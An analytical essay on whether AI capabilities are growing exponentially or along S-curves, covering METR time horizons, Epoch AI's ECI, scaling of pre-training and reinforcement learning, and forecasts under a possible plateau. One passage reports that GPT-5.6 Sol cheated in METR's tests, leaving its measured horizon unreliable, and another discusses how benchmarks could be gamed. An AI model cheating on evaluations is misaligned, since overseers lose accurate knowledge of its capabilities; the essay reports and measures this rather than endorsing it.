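Claude Opus 4.5 came out five days after GPT-5.1 Codex Max and reached 289 minutes on the same older tasks, well above the ceiling. METR added that figure to its results in December 2025, but Ge and colleagues' paper, dated 9 February 2026, omits the model. Including it would have added a point well above the curve where the sigmoid was supposed to be flattening, but would not have settled the matter, because the model's error range includes 206 minutes.

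METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) puts the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at 11 hours and 59 minutes, more than three times the ceiling. Some of the difference could come from the new tasks, which raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%, but raising the ceiling by the same percentage only brings it to 5.3 hours. In May 2026, METR added Claude Mythos Preview, with an estimate of at least 16 hours.

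The inflection date is also wrong. After an inflection point, the horizon should gain fewer and fewer minutes per month. On the new tasks, it gained 106 minutes in the 109 days between GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, then about 400 minutes in the 73 days between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. When METR excluded publicly available tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon was 7 hours and 11 minutes. Even with that lower figure, the second gain would be slightly larger than the first, in two-thirds of the time.

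These results are evidence against the curve, but Ge and colleagues did not offer it as a forecast. They wrote that they wanted to show how fragile forecasts of exponential growth are, and that continued exponential improvement was plausible. They were right that METR's data up to late 2025 were compatible with very different futures, as the LessWrong reanalysis also found.

The version for ICML, a machine-learning conference, has a bolder title. The preprint's title asked whether capabilities are increasing exponentially, while the full title of *Position* states that they are not. The abstract still puts the inflection point in the past and disclaims any rigorous forecast. The main addition is a call for better ways to evaluate forecasts about AI, and how the fitted sigmoid fared lends some support to that call.

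### Base models, reasoning and new techniques

Ge and colleagues also proposed a reason why growth might look exponential and then stop. They divide a model's capability into what it can do without reasoning and what training it to reason adds:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

The base and reasoning terms are each a logistic function of the release date, and the reasoning term is zero for models that don't reason. The constants γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each term contributes. On this account, base models improved rapidly until further scaling became too expensive, and reasoning then kept overall growth going. The fitted inflection points are 21 November 2024 for base capability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. The forecast stays close to METR's until about July 2026 and then levels off.

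The inflection date for base capability rests on little evidence. The last model without reasoning among the 15 is Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024, a month before the supposed inflection point. Models without reasoning kept improving on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), where that version of Claude scores 134.3 and GPT-4.5, released four months later, scores 137.6. Epoch AI's trend for such models is 6 points a year, or 2 points in four months, so the gain of 3.3 points shows no sign of a slowdown.

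Ge and colleagues found support for the sigmoids by trying other shapes in the same formula. The error was 203.69 when both parts were logistic and 2,874.67 when both were exponential. But the exponential version becomes METR's single exponential if the reasoning term shrinks to zero, and METR's curve had an error of 339.93, so the more flexible version could have done at least as well. Its error was about eight times METR's because the researchers fitted it to the models' success on individual tasks and then measured its error in minutes. The gap between the logistic and exponential versions therefore isn't good evidence about the shape of progress.

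The paper's theorem concerns a simplified version in which k technologies multiply together, each following a logistic curve that rises from 0 to 1. If σ is that curve and the inflection points are α apart, with α at least 2, capability at time x is

f(x) = σ(x - α) × σ(x - 2α) × ... × σ(x - kα)

The theorem is that f grows roughly like exp(kx) before the first inflection point and stays between 1/4 and 1 after the last. This is because each technology adds about 1 to the growth rate while it is young and almost nothing once it is mature. With three technologies spaced well apart, the growth rate therefore falls from about 3 to 2, then to 1, then to zero.

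The plateau follows from the assumptions, because a product of numbers below 1 can't exceed 1. The theorem assumes a number of technologies fixed in advance, so it can't be used to predict whether another will arrive. Ge and colleagues recognise this and leave it to people who know the field to judge how likely another breakthrough is.

The theorem also describes growth that slows at every stage, but METR's doubling time has become shorter since 2024. The theorem leaves out the "1 +" in the formula that Ge and colleagues fitted to the data. The "1 +" lets reasoning begin with no effect and then speed up growth, so the fitted formula can produce this acceleration.

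With the "1 +" restored, a chain of sigmoids can also grow exponentially for a long time. Suppose a new technique arrives every two years and each one eventually multiplies the horizon by eight. That is three doublings every two years, so the horizon doubles every eight months on average, even though each technique follows its own S-curve. Airspeed records grew in a similar way while new engines kept replacing old ones. If no new technique arrives, growth stops once the last one matures.

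The later data don't undermine this part of the argument, which is that a forecast depends on whether new techniques are coming, and a curve fitted to past results can't show that. Such a curve can predict too much progress or too little. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates the model's time horizon on tasks it must complete without writing out its reasoning. A forecast based on data up to April 2026 had suggested that models could pass 7 minutes on this measure by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, probably reached 15 to 40 minutes, though the tasks were almost too easy to give a reliable figure. Astra's looped design may partly explain this result, and a forecast based on earlier models could not have allowed for it.

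### Why METR's tasks no longer measure the best models well

METR estimates a horizon by fitting a curve to a model's success on tasks of different lengths and finding where it crosses 50%:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. This curve is logistic in the logarithm of task length, so its shape is not evidence for or against logistic progress over time.

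Locating the 50% point requires plenty of tasks that the model fails. In its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), METR described even the enlarged set as "now nearly saturated". Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and none takes more than 30 hours. METR had timed people on just five of those 31 and relied on estimates for the rest. Among the estimates it could check against real times, about 80% were within a factor of four. Such errors probably inflate the highest horizons, because the tasks listed as longest are more likely to have been overestimated.

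A few tasks can therefore change the result greatly. Opus 4.6's horizon drops from 12 hours to about 7 when public tasks are excluded. METR attributes the drop mainly to five open-ended problems in machine-learning research, on which the model did unusually well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them. *How to game the METR plot* points out that earlier results also depended on few tasks, since the best models of 2025 had horizons of one to four hours and METR had only 14 tasks in that range. It argues that developers could raise their models' horizons by training on the publicly listed topics, perhaps without meaning to.

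The shape of the fitted curve can also distort the estimated horizon. METR tried replacing all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes with successes. This hypothetical model is strictly better than the real one, but its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. This happens because the curve uses the same slope, β, for easy and hard tasks. Occasional failures on very easy tasks make the whole curve shallower, which moves the point where it crosses 50% toward longer tasks. Fitting other reasonable curves lowers recent models' horizons by up to 35%.

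Cheating has made matters worse. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the horizon depended on how it scored the runs in which the model had cheated:

| Treatment of cheating | Horizon (hours) | Error range (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure | 11.3 | 5–40 |
| Left out | 71 | 13–11,400 |
| Counted as success | Over 270 | Beyond reliable measurement |

METR considers none of the three measurements robust. They still rule out some possibilities, since even 5 hours is above the ceiling of the sigmoid that Ge and colleagues fitted. But they can't show whether growth sped up or slowed after February 2026.

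A sigmoid with a much higher ceiling therefore remains possible. If the ceiling were 100 hours, a model with a horizon of 12 hours would be 12% below the matching exponential, which is far less than the uncertainty in METR's figures. To detect the bend, METR would need many more tasks that take people several days or weeks, and accurate measurements of how long they take.

### Evidence of acceleration

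Other measures can show whether METR's tasks are misleading. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026), Epoch AI compared trends in four: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. For each measure, Epoch AI fitted eight curves to the results up to a certain date, measured each curve's error over the following six months, then added the next result and repeated the process. This is a better test than Ge and colleagues' comparison, because an extra adjustable number can make a curve fit past results more closely but predict future ones less accurately.

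Progress had sped up on three of the four measures. Two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, fit the data best overall. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several curves that bend smoothly upwards fit almost as well, so the study doesn't establish exactly how fast progress is accelerating.

WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fit its results best. In this test, models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not focused their reinforcement learning on such conditions. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change. The other three measures consist largely of programming and mathematics, where software can check answers and reinforcement learning works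 best. Progress may not have sped up as much in areas such as writing.

The three positive results are not fully independent either. For example, the ECI and the mathematics index share some benchmarks, so a quirk in those benchmarks could affect both.

The study shows that a straight line rose too slowly for most of these measures. But none of its eight curves has a ceiling, so it did not test whether a sigmoid would predict the later results better. Only two of the curves could have shown even a slowdown.

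An earlier analysis by Epoch AI dated the acceleration in the ECI to April 2024, when the best score's growth rose from about 8 points a year to about 15. The 90% range for the date is March 2023 to August 2024, and the new growth rate could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3.1 times the old one. Epoch AI compared a line with one bend only with a single straight line, so a gradual acceleration might have fitted just as well.

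Epoch AI updated the trend with data from 1 September 2026 and found that the best reasoning models had gained about 14 points a year on the ECI since September 2024. The record scores show no sign of a bend. They rose from 136.6 for o1-mini in September 2024 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025, or about 14.8 points a year, and then to 162.5 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, or about 14.9 points a year. If the ECI had been following a sigmoid with an inflection point in June 2025, the second rate should have been lower, unless the sigmoid's ceiling was so high that the slowdown was too small to see.

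### The same progress on three scales

A steady gain of 14 points a year on the ECI and a horizon that doubles every few months can describe the same progress. With a doubling time of 131 days, the horizon doubles about 2.8 times a year, so each doubling corresponds to roughly 5 ECI points. The table shows an imaginary series of models that gains 10 points a year and whose horizon doubles twice a year. The last column uses METR's formula with β equal to 1.

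| Year | Capability index | Time horizon | Success on four-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 15 minutes | 6% |
| 1 | 110 | 1 hour | 20% |
| 2 | 120 | 4 hours | 50% |
| 3 | 130 | 16 hours | 80% |
| 4 | 140 | 64 hours | 94% |

The index rises in a straight line, the horizon exponentially, and the success rate along a sigmoid. The sigmoid's inflection point is in year 2 only because the tasks are four hours long. With the same models and 16-hour tasks, it would be in year 3.

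Any test scored as a percentage has this problem. *Large language models are not improving exponentially*, an essay on Substack, criticises the management professor Ethan Mollick for calling the progress in four charts exponential when all four show percentages. On GDPval, a test that compares AI with human professionals, Mollick's fitted exponential would have passed 100% in April 2026. The essay is right that a score above 100% makes no sense, but its conclusion that progress in AI is logistic and slowing doesn't follow. In the table, the success rates rise more slowly after year 2 even though the horizon keeps quadrupling every year.

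The choice between the index and the horizon is less clear. Because the ECI is built on the logistic function, adding a fixed number of points multiplies the odds of success on a given benchmark by a fixed factor. But the step from 130 to 140 may differ in usefulness and difficulty from the step from 150 to 160. The horizon is measured in time, a more familiar unit, but a task that takes a person twice as long isn't necessarily twice as difficult. The LessWrong reanalysis found that tasks of the same length often differ in difficulty for AI by as much as tasks whose lengths differ almost fivefold.

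An inflection point can therefore appear or disappear when the scale changes. If a horizon measured in minutes follows a logistic curve, its logarithm has no inflection point, because the logarithm's growth slows from the start. Even if Ge and colleagues' curve had been right, the inflection point they dated to June 2025 would not have appeared on a logarithmic chart.

A plateau depends less on the choice of scale. If the best horizon stayed at 12 hours for two years, the curve would be flat in minutes, in logarithms and on any other scale that keeps the models in the same order. The clearest evidence for flattening would be a long period in which new models failed to beat old ones on several measures, while the tests still contained many tasks the models could not do.

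## Are the main training methods near their limits?

Past scores can't show how long developers can sustain such gains, because that depends on how much models will improve with more pre-training, more reinforcement learning and more computation while answering. A method has reached a hard limit when using more of it no longer helps. It can reach an economic limit earlier, when using more still helps but the next improvement costs more than anyone will pay.

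### Why steady gains need exponentially growing inputs

In pre-training, the error in predicting text falls roughly as a power law:

error = E + A × C^(-α)

Here C is the number of arithmetic operations in training, E is the error that no amount of training can remove, and A and α are constants. Suppose α is 0.05. Ten times as much computation then cuts the removable part of the error by about 11% (10^(-0.05) ≈ 0.89). The next tenfold increase removes 11% of what is left. Halving the removable error takes about a million (2²⁰) times as much computation.

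Returns diminish from the start of such a curve, so diminishing returns alone don't show that a method is nearly exhausted. But steady progress does require exponentially growing inputs. Cutting the removable error by 11% every year takes ten times as much computation as the year before. If computation grows only fourfold a year, the error falls by 6.7% a year.

A small fall in error can still bring a large gain in what a model can do. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. The logarithm of the time horizon rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of training computation, so exponential growth in computation would produce exponential growth in the horizon. In the paper's model, halving the growth rate of computation makes the horizon take twice as long to double. A shortage of money or chips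 could therefore slow progress even if every training method still worked.

This link fits the years since 2024 less well. METR's doubling time for that period is less than half its long-run value, but computation in the largest training runs has grown steadily for a decade, by about fourfold a year, according to the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026). The faster progress probably came from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning.

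### Pre-training

To find out what a given amount of pre-training makes possible, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, collected results for about 5,000 models from public leaderboards and tested another 2,400 themselves. Most were open models that different teams had post-trained in different ways. For each of six tests, the researchers estimated the score that only 2% of models beat at each level of pre-training computation. They fitted this upper bound with a sigmoid:

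bound = y₀ + L / (1 + exp(-(a + bz)))

Here z is the logarithm of the computation, y₀ is the lowest score, y₀ + L is the ceiling, and a and b set the position and steepness of the rise. The estimated bound with 10²⁴ operations is 83% for following instructions, 54% for the hardest problems in a mathematics test, and 42% for the science test GPQA.

The researchers then fitted the curve to models from one period and checked it on models from the next, up to March 2025. On four of the six tests, the share of newer models below the bound stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. But a shortfall of two points means that 4% of the newer models scored above the bound, twice as many as intended. A bound that ignored computation missed its target by 3.6 points on average, against 2.2 for the sigmoid. The check covered only levels of computation found in both periods, so it did not test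 whether the curve can predict the results of a larger training run.

The bound kept rising in mathematics. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the best attainable mathematics score for a model with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% to 94% between the earliest and latest dates in their data. On MMLU-Pro, a test that depends more on knowledge, it rose from 15% to 52%, and larger models kept their advantage. Base models already scored close to the bound on MMLU-Pro but far below it in mathematics, so better post-training could raise mathematics scores much more. This fits Li's argument that developers can pack reasoning into fewer parameters more easily than they can pack facts.

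Some of the rise in mathematics could come from test questions in the training data. The researchers looked for this by checking whether newer models did better on AIME 2025 than their scores on an older test, MATH-500, would predict. The difference was not statistically significant. But MATH-500 comes from the same public collection as the mathematics test in the main study, so this check can't rule out contamination of that test.

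The ceilings in these curves are not evidence that pre-training is close to a hard limit. No score can exceed 100%, so any good fit must level off, and the results in mathematics show how quickly better post-training can make an estimated bound out of date. The study also gives some reason to think that pre-training brings general improvement, because when the researchers reduced the six scores to principal components, only the first component rose clearly with pre-training computation.

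### Reinforcement learning

Returns to reinforcement learning seem to follow a different curve. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) found that a sigmoid described them more reliably than a power law:

R = R₀ + (A - R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R is the share of problems that the model solves after training with computation C, R₀ is the share before training, and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the computation that produces half of the total gain, and B sets how steeply R rises. The table shows an invented example in which R₀ is 20%, A is 80%, B is 1 and C_mid is 100.

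| Computation | Score (%) | Gain from the last tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.6 | |
| 10 | 25.5 | 4.9 |
| 100 | 50.0 | 24.5 |
| 1,000 | 74.5 | 24.5 |
| 10,000 | 79.4 | 4.9 |

A developer who measured only from 10 to 1,000 would see two equal gains and no sign of the ceiling. This problem is common, because *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that the plateau usually appears only after much more training than most researchers can afford. In its experiments, a sigmoid and a straight line against the logarithm of computation both fitted the data almost perfectly. In mathematics, both also predicted scores well at up to twice the computation used for the fit, though they did less well in coding and planning. Doubling is less than a third of a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale, so this accuracy is little help in predicting scores at ten or a hundred times the computation.

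The ceiling also depends on the base model. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that models with lower pre-training error scored higher after reinforcement learning, with correlations between -0.93 and -0.99. Models that had seen more text in pre-training also gained more from each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning. The ceiling varied with pre-training error too, although the researchers could estimate it only for models with 20 million parameters. If the same holds for large models, a developer who reaches the ceiling can raise it by starting from a better base model.

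### Ord's argument that reinforcement learning scales poorly

Reinforcement learning may be too expensive to scale much further, even if it is far below its ceiling. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, made this case in October 2025 in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* He started from two charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. One shows o1's AIME score as training increases, and the other shows its score as it uses more computation to answer.

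About 100 times as much computation while answering raised the score from roughly 20% to 80%, whereas about 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it from roughly 33% to 66%. Ord concludes that the slope for training is about half as steep, so a climb from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much training. Without rounding the slope, the figure is about 4,300 times, still far more than the 100 times needed while answering. A later OpenAI chart shows a similar slope for training, with o1 and o3 together climbing from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase.

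By this rule, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning helps about as much as making answers three times as long. Which option takes less compute depends on how much reinforcement learning the developer already does. Suppose training a model takes 100 units of compute, and answering users' questions over the model's lifetime takes another 100. Tripling the length of the answers adds 200 units. If reinforcement learning makes up 1 of the 100 training units, multiplying it by ten adds only 9. If it makes up 50, multiplying it by ten adds 450, which is more than longer answers would add.

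Ord argues that developers were quickly moving from the first situation to the second. An xAI chart from July 2025 suggested that Grok 4 had used about as much computation for reinforcement learning as for pre-training. Another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning would multiply the total computation by 5.5. Ord also estimates that a gain as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take a million times as much reinforcement learning, which is impossible for the foreseeable future. He reaches this figure by combining several rough rules, so it is much less certain than the slope in OpenAI's charts.

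Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) mainly objects that the evidence is thin. OpenAI plotted few points and removed the numbers from the horizontal axes. o1 and o3 were also early models, and OpenAI had little reason to economise on a stage of training that was still cheap. Epoch AI also points out that the slope depends on the training method. In the experiments behind the sigmoid formula, an improved recipe had more than twice the slope of GRPO, though with far less computation than OpenAI used. If a developer doubled o1's slope, going from 20% to 80% would take 100 times as much training instead of 10,000 times.

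The newer finding that better pre-training makes reinforcement learning more productive is also a reason not to treat o1's slope as constant. But Ord's point about the budget doesn't depend on the exact slope. When reinforcement learning was 1% of the cost of training, developers could multiply it by ten with little increase in the total cost, but they can do that only once.

### More computation while answering

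If further reinforcement learning is too expensive, the obvious alternative is to let models reason for longer. Ord finds that using 100 times as much computation to answer questions often raises a benchmark score from 20% to 80%, but some models level off below 80%. A model would have a hard limit if there were problems it couldn't solve however long it reasoned. Cost is a more pressing limit, because the developer pays for training once but for a long answer every time somebody asks a question.

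The two methods are also hard to separate. Ord argues that reinforcement learning mostly helped models make good use of a much longer chain of thought, about 30 times longer in one of his examples. Epoch AI largely agrees, but adds that reinforcement learning also lets models complete tasks they could not complete before with any amount of reasoning. Those tasks often need many steps, so users still pay for long answers.

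The disagreement is over how long these costs last. In April 2025, o4-mini needed around 43 million tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath. In December, GPT-5.2 needed only about 5 million to reach that score. Each of its tokens cost more, but the total cost fell to about a third in eight months. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the price of a given capability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. At the faster rate, a task that costs $50,000 when a model can first do it would cost $5,000 a year later and $500 the year after.

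Epoch AI warns that these figures may be too favourable, because small models trained to imitate larger ones tend to do better on benchmarks than in other work. Even if last year's abilities become cheap, Ord could still be right about the cost of the newest ones if each new capability needs a longer chain of thought than the last.

### Does reinforcement learning create new abilities?

The hard limit of reinforcement learning depends partly on whether it can teach a model something new or only brings out what pre-training put there. To tell these apart, researchers give a model many attempts at each problem. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p,

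pass@k = 1 - (1 - p)^k

A model that solves a problem on 5% of attempts has a pass@128 of 99.9%. Training might raise its success rate on a single attempt to 60%, a large improvement for users, but pass@128 would hardly change. A clear rise in pass@128 suggests that the model can now solve problems that used to be out of reach, or almost out of reach. Pass@128 can't distinguish between these two cases, because a model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts scores only 1.3%.

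In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) used only synthetic training data, so they knew what their models had seen, which is uncertain for commercial models. They trained models with 100 million parameters on arithmetic word problems that took 2 to 10 operations to solve. They then trained the models with GRPO on problems of different lengths and counted an answer as correct only if every step was right.

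On problems of up to 10 operations, reinforcement learning improved accuracy on single attempts but never pass@128, the share of problems solved at least once in 128 attempts. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model occasionally solved, raised pass@128 by up to 42% on those problems and harder ones with 15 to 20 operations. So reinforcement learning did extend the models' abilities, but it worked best on problems they could already solve some of the time.

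The models also needed some relevant pre-training. In another experiment, the researchers changed the setting of the problems, for example from animals in a zoo to teachers in a school. If the new setting made up 0.1% or less of the pre-training data, reinforcement learning did not carry the skill over to it. At 1%, the skill carried over even to the longest problems, although the pre-training examples in that setting had only two operations. These models are tiny and the problems artificial, but the experiment explains why earlier studies disagreed. Those that found no new ability had mostly tested mathematics and coding, which pre-training already covers well.

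Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compression*, looked for new solutions in more realistic models. They gave each model 224 attempts at each of 100 problems, 40 from an easier competition and 60 from AIME. The attempts were spread over the original wording, paraphrases, translations and versions with different numbers. The base models already solved nearly all the easier problems within 224 attempts. The table shows the share of AIME problems that each model solved at least once.

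| Model | Base (%) | After imitating a stronger model's solutions (%) | Alibaba's released version (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 47 | 77 | 90 |
| Qwen3-8B | 55 | 83 | 90 |

These gains are far too large to be chance, and they show that post-training can make new solutions reachable. But Alibaba trained the released versions of these two models to match larger models, first on the larger models' answers and then on the two models' own answers, so the gains did not come from reinforcement learning. Training a model to match a stronger one can give it methods that it would never find alone.

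DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL was the only model in the study trained with reinforcement learning. On AIME, it did worse than the researchers' own imitation-trained version, both with one attempt and with 224. Across the whole set of problems, its advantage was mainly in getting answers right the first time. Because this is one older model, which DeepSeek had prepared with different examples, the result can't show what longer reinforcement learning would do.

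Some skills may have to be in place before post-training starts. In a part of *Physics of Language Models* dated December 2025, Allen-Zhu tested base models with up to 8 billion parameters on a very simple puzzle. The models were given three people's birth years, told that three other people were each born in the same year as one of the first three, and had to say when one of those other people was born. After training on a trillion tokens, most models did no better than guessing, which would be right 33% of the time. The largest ordinary models got about half right.

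Allen-Zhu argues that such gaps are hard to repair later. In an earlier experiment, a model pre-trained only on error-free solutions did not learn to correct mistakes through fine-tuning unless the fine-tuning lasted about as long as pre-training. But that experiment tested fine-tuning, and Allen-Zhu did not try reinforcement learning on the models that failed the puzzle. Allen-Zhu also accepts that long reinforcement learning can expand what a base model can do.

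These results are reasonably consistent. Reinforcement learning needs an occasional success to reward, but each round of training may bring harder problems within reach of the next. Zhang, Neubig and Yue suggest moving on to those harder problems as the model improves. Nobody has shown how far this can go before pre-training limits it.

### Did progress slow in 2026?

If reinforcement learning sped up progress only because developers were multiplying a very small budget for it, progress should slow once reinforcement learning uses a large share of computation. A comment on the LessWrong post *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* made this argument and described the recent acceleration as plausibly a one-off effect that would bring the older trend forward by less than a year.

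So far, the results don't show such a slowdown. Early in 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities again* calculated that the long-run trend would put the best time horizon somewhat below 20 hours by the end of the year. Its median forecast was 24 hours, to allow for faster recent growth. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February, and METR estimated at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview in May. So most of the growth the long-run trend predicted for the year had happened by spring. METR's tasks can't reliably show what happened after that, but the best ECI scores kept rising at about the same rate until at least June.

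Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* records a similar change of mind. Its author had expected progress in 2026 to be a bit slower than in 2025 but came to expect it to be considerably faster. One reason was that models had become more useful for AI research. Another was their success on large programming tasks whose results are easy to check. The author had expected the time horizon on these tasks to be about four times METR's figure and now puts it at about 20 times.

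None of this refutes the argument about budgets. Developers don't publish how they divide their computation, so when these models came out, reinforcement learning may not have reached the stage where further gains take much more computation. Larger pre-training runs or new methods may also have made up for falling returns from reinforcement learning. A slowdown in 2027 would still be consistent with the forecast, although the forecast becomes harder to test if its date keeps moving back.

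### Efficiency, new techniques and AI-assisted research

Developers can offset diminishing returns by getting more from each unit of computation. Genewein and colleagues multiply three yearly growth rates to estimate the growth of "effective" computation:

1.5 (cheaper hardware) × 2.5 (more investment) × 3 (better algorithms) = 11.25

Genewein and colleagues round this product to ten. If investment stopped growing, the product would be 4.5. Assuming that capability rises with the logarithm of effective computation, progress would continue at about 62% of its former pace. That may be optimistic, because researchers need computation to test new algorithms. The algorithmic factor is also uncertain. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* puts it at about 3.5, and another estimate that Genewein and colleagues cite is about 6.

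A single technique can measurably improve training efficiency. Allen-Zhu added small connections between neighbouring tokens, called Canon layers, to otherwise identical models. An 8-billion-parameter model with these layers needed about 30% fewer training tokens than one without them to reach the same score on a general knowledge test, and each training step took only 2% to 3% longer. Three independent improvements of this size would nearly triple efficiency. The saving showed no sign of shrinking between 1.3 and 8 billion parameters, but nobody has published the same comparison for a model of commercial size.

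Many new training methods save less computation than claimed. Allen-Zhu cites a study of new training algorithms that were supposed to save 29% to 50%. In models with 1.2 billion parameters, they saved at most 9% compared with a well-tuned standard method.

Better data can help in the same way if fresh text becomes scarce. Nvidia filtered web pages for quality and had language models rewrite some of them. Models trained on this collection scored on average 3 and 7 points higher than models of the same size trained on the same number of tokens from two widely used alternatives. Genewein and colleagues also expect that models could learn from data they generate by acting in simulations or the real world. This would ease a shortage of text but still require a lot of computation.

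AI-assisted research could have the largest effect, but it is the hardest to measure. If better models speed up research that produces still better models, each doubling of capability could take less time than the last. If the first took 12 months, the second 6, the third 3 and so on, an unlimited number of doublings would fit into two years. Genewein and colleagues consider this mathematically possible, but say that physical and economic obstacles would normally stop the acceleration long before then, leaving another S-shaped curve. They say that the automation of AI research has only just begun and that nobody knows when those obstacles will take effect.

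In an early published example, Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models write and improve programs, had cut Gemini's training time by 1%. About 110 cuts of that size would match one year of threefold improvement in algorithms.

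## What a plateau would mean for forecasts

Better algorithms and AI-assisted research may or may not keep making up for diminishing returns, so a forecast should allow for a plateau without assuming one. How much a plateau changes the forecast depends on which kind it is. People use the word for a benchmark that has become too easy, slower improvement, a hard ceiling, and the point where better models cost more than they are worth.

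### Four kinds of plateau

A benchmark can't measure the recent trend once the best models solve nearly all its tasks, and METR's tasks were close to that point in spring 2026. This makes forecasts less certain, but it is no reason to expect slower progress. Measuring the trend again requires harder tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's measurements with tasks that should take people far longer (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). Growth on tasks with checkable answers was still exponential, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take people about a work week, and that this length doubles roughly every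 3.6 months.

Slower general improvement lengthens the wait for every forecast date proportionally. If the time horizon takes twice as long to double, reaching any given horizon also takes twice as long.

A hard ceiling removes every target above it from the forecast and hardly affects targets far below it.

An economic limit is harder to turn into forecast dates. Raffel compares language models with airliners, where supersonic flight met such a limit even though Boeing had given it priority over the 747. He suspects that language models have already reached a similar point for many uses. He retells a story from the programmer Simon Willison, who asked Claude Fable to fix a small fault in a web page. The model built its own system for running the page and taking screenshots, then changed two lines. Raffel thinks a weaker model with suitable tools would have done the job better.

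But this limit moves as costs fall. Raffel cites an Epoch AI estimate that the computation needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a capability that costs ten times what it is worth becomes affordable after 3.3 halvings, or about 27 months. So an economic limit only delays a capability, as long as efficiency keeps improving after developers stop building larger models. The limit also depends on the buyer. Someone who wants a taco recipe gains nothing from a model that can solve open math problems, while a mathematician might pay a lot for it.

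### From two days of work to a month

Suppose the best model has a time horizon of 16 hours, METR's minimum estimate for Claude Mythos Preview, and we want to know when a successor will reach 167 hours, about a month of work. The number of doublings required is

log₂(167 / 16) = 3.4

Multiplying this by the doubling time gives the first three rows of the table. The last two rows assume a logistic curve whose matching exponential doubles every four months.

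| Growth after 16 hours | Time to reach 167 hours |
|---|---|
| Doubling every 4 months | 14 months |
| Doubling every 7 months | 24 months |
| Doubling every 12 months | 41 months |
| Logistic, with a ceiling of 200 hours | 23 months |
| Logistic, with a ceiling of 100 hours | Never |

In the logistic rows, h/(K - h) grows exponentially throughout. With a ceiling of 200 hours, this ratio has to rise from 16/184 to 167/33, which takes 5.9 doublings. With a ceiling of 1,000 hours it takes 3.6, so that ceiling delays the month-long horizon by only about a month. A ceiling matters to this forecast only if it is near or below the target.

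The starting point is uncertain too. METR (2026) estimates that correcting for errors in task lengths could lower the best models' horizons by about 30%, but can't rule out no reduction or one as large as 60%. A starting point 60% lower would require another 1.3 doublings, which would add five months if the doubling time is four months and 16 months if it is twelve. Starting from a 40-hour work week instead would leave 2.1 doublings, or about seven months at the pace in Faisal's article.

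### A small chance of a ceiling

Forecasters rarely know whether there is a ceiling, so they have to give it a probability. If c is the probability that a ceiling lies below the target, and F(T) is the probability of reaching the target within T months when there is no such ceiling, then

probability of reaching the target within T months = (1 - c) × F(T)

Suppose that without a ceiling the median wait is 24 months and the chance of waiting less than 48 months is 90%. The table uses a lognormal distribution, in which a wait of less than half the median is as likely as one of more than twice the median.

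| Chance of a ceiling below the target | 50% likely within | 80% likely within | 90% likely within |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 24 months | 38 months | 48 months |
| 5% | 25 months | 41 months | 58 months |
| 10% | 26 months | 46 months | Never |
| 20% | 29 months | Never | Never |
| 40% | 41 months | Never | Never |

A 10% chance that progress will stop short of a capability moves the median forecast by only two months, but it means the chance that the capability ever arrives can't exceed 90%. That hardly matters to someone preparing for a dangerous capability, though it does matter to someone borrowing money on the assumption that the capability will arrive.

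### How long should a trend last?

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, suggests that people who have no model of what drives a trend should expect it to last about as long again as it already has, a rule he calls Lindy's Law. He counts seven years of rapid progress since 2019 and calculates a 22% chance that it will end within the next two years.

To derive that figure, let a be the trend's age and L its total length. If we look at the trend at a random moment of its life, a/L is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The trend lasts at least t more years if L is at least a + t, which is the same as a/L being at most a/(a + t). So

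probability of ending within t years = 1 - a/(a + t)

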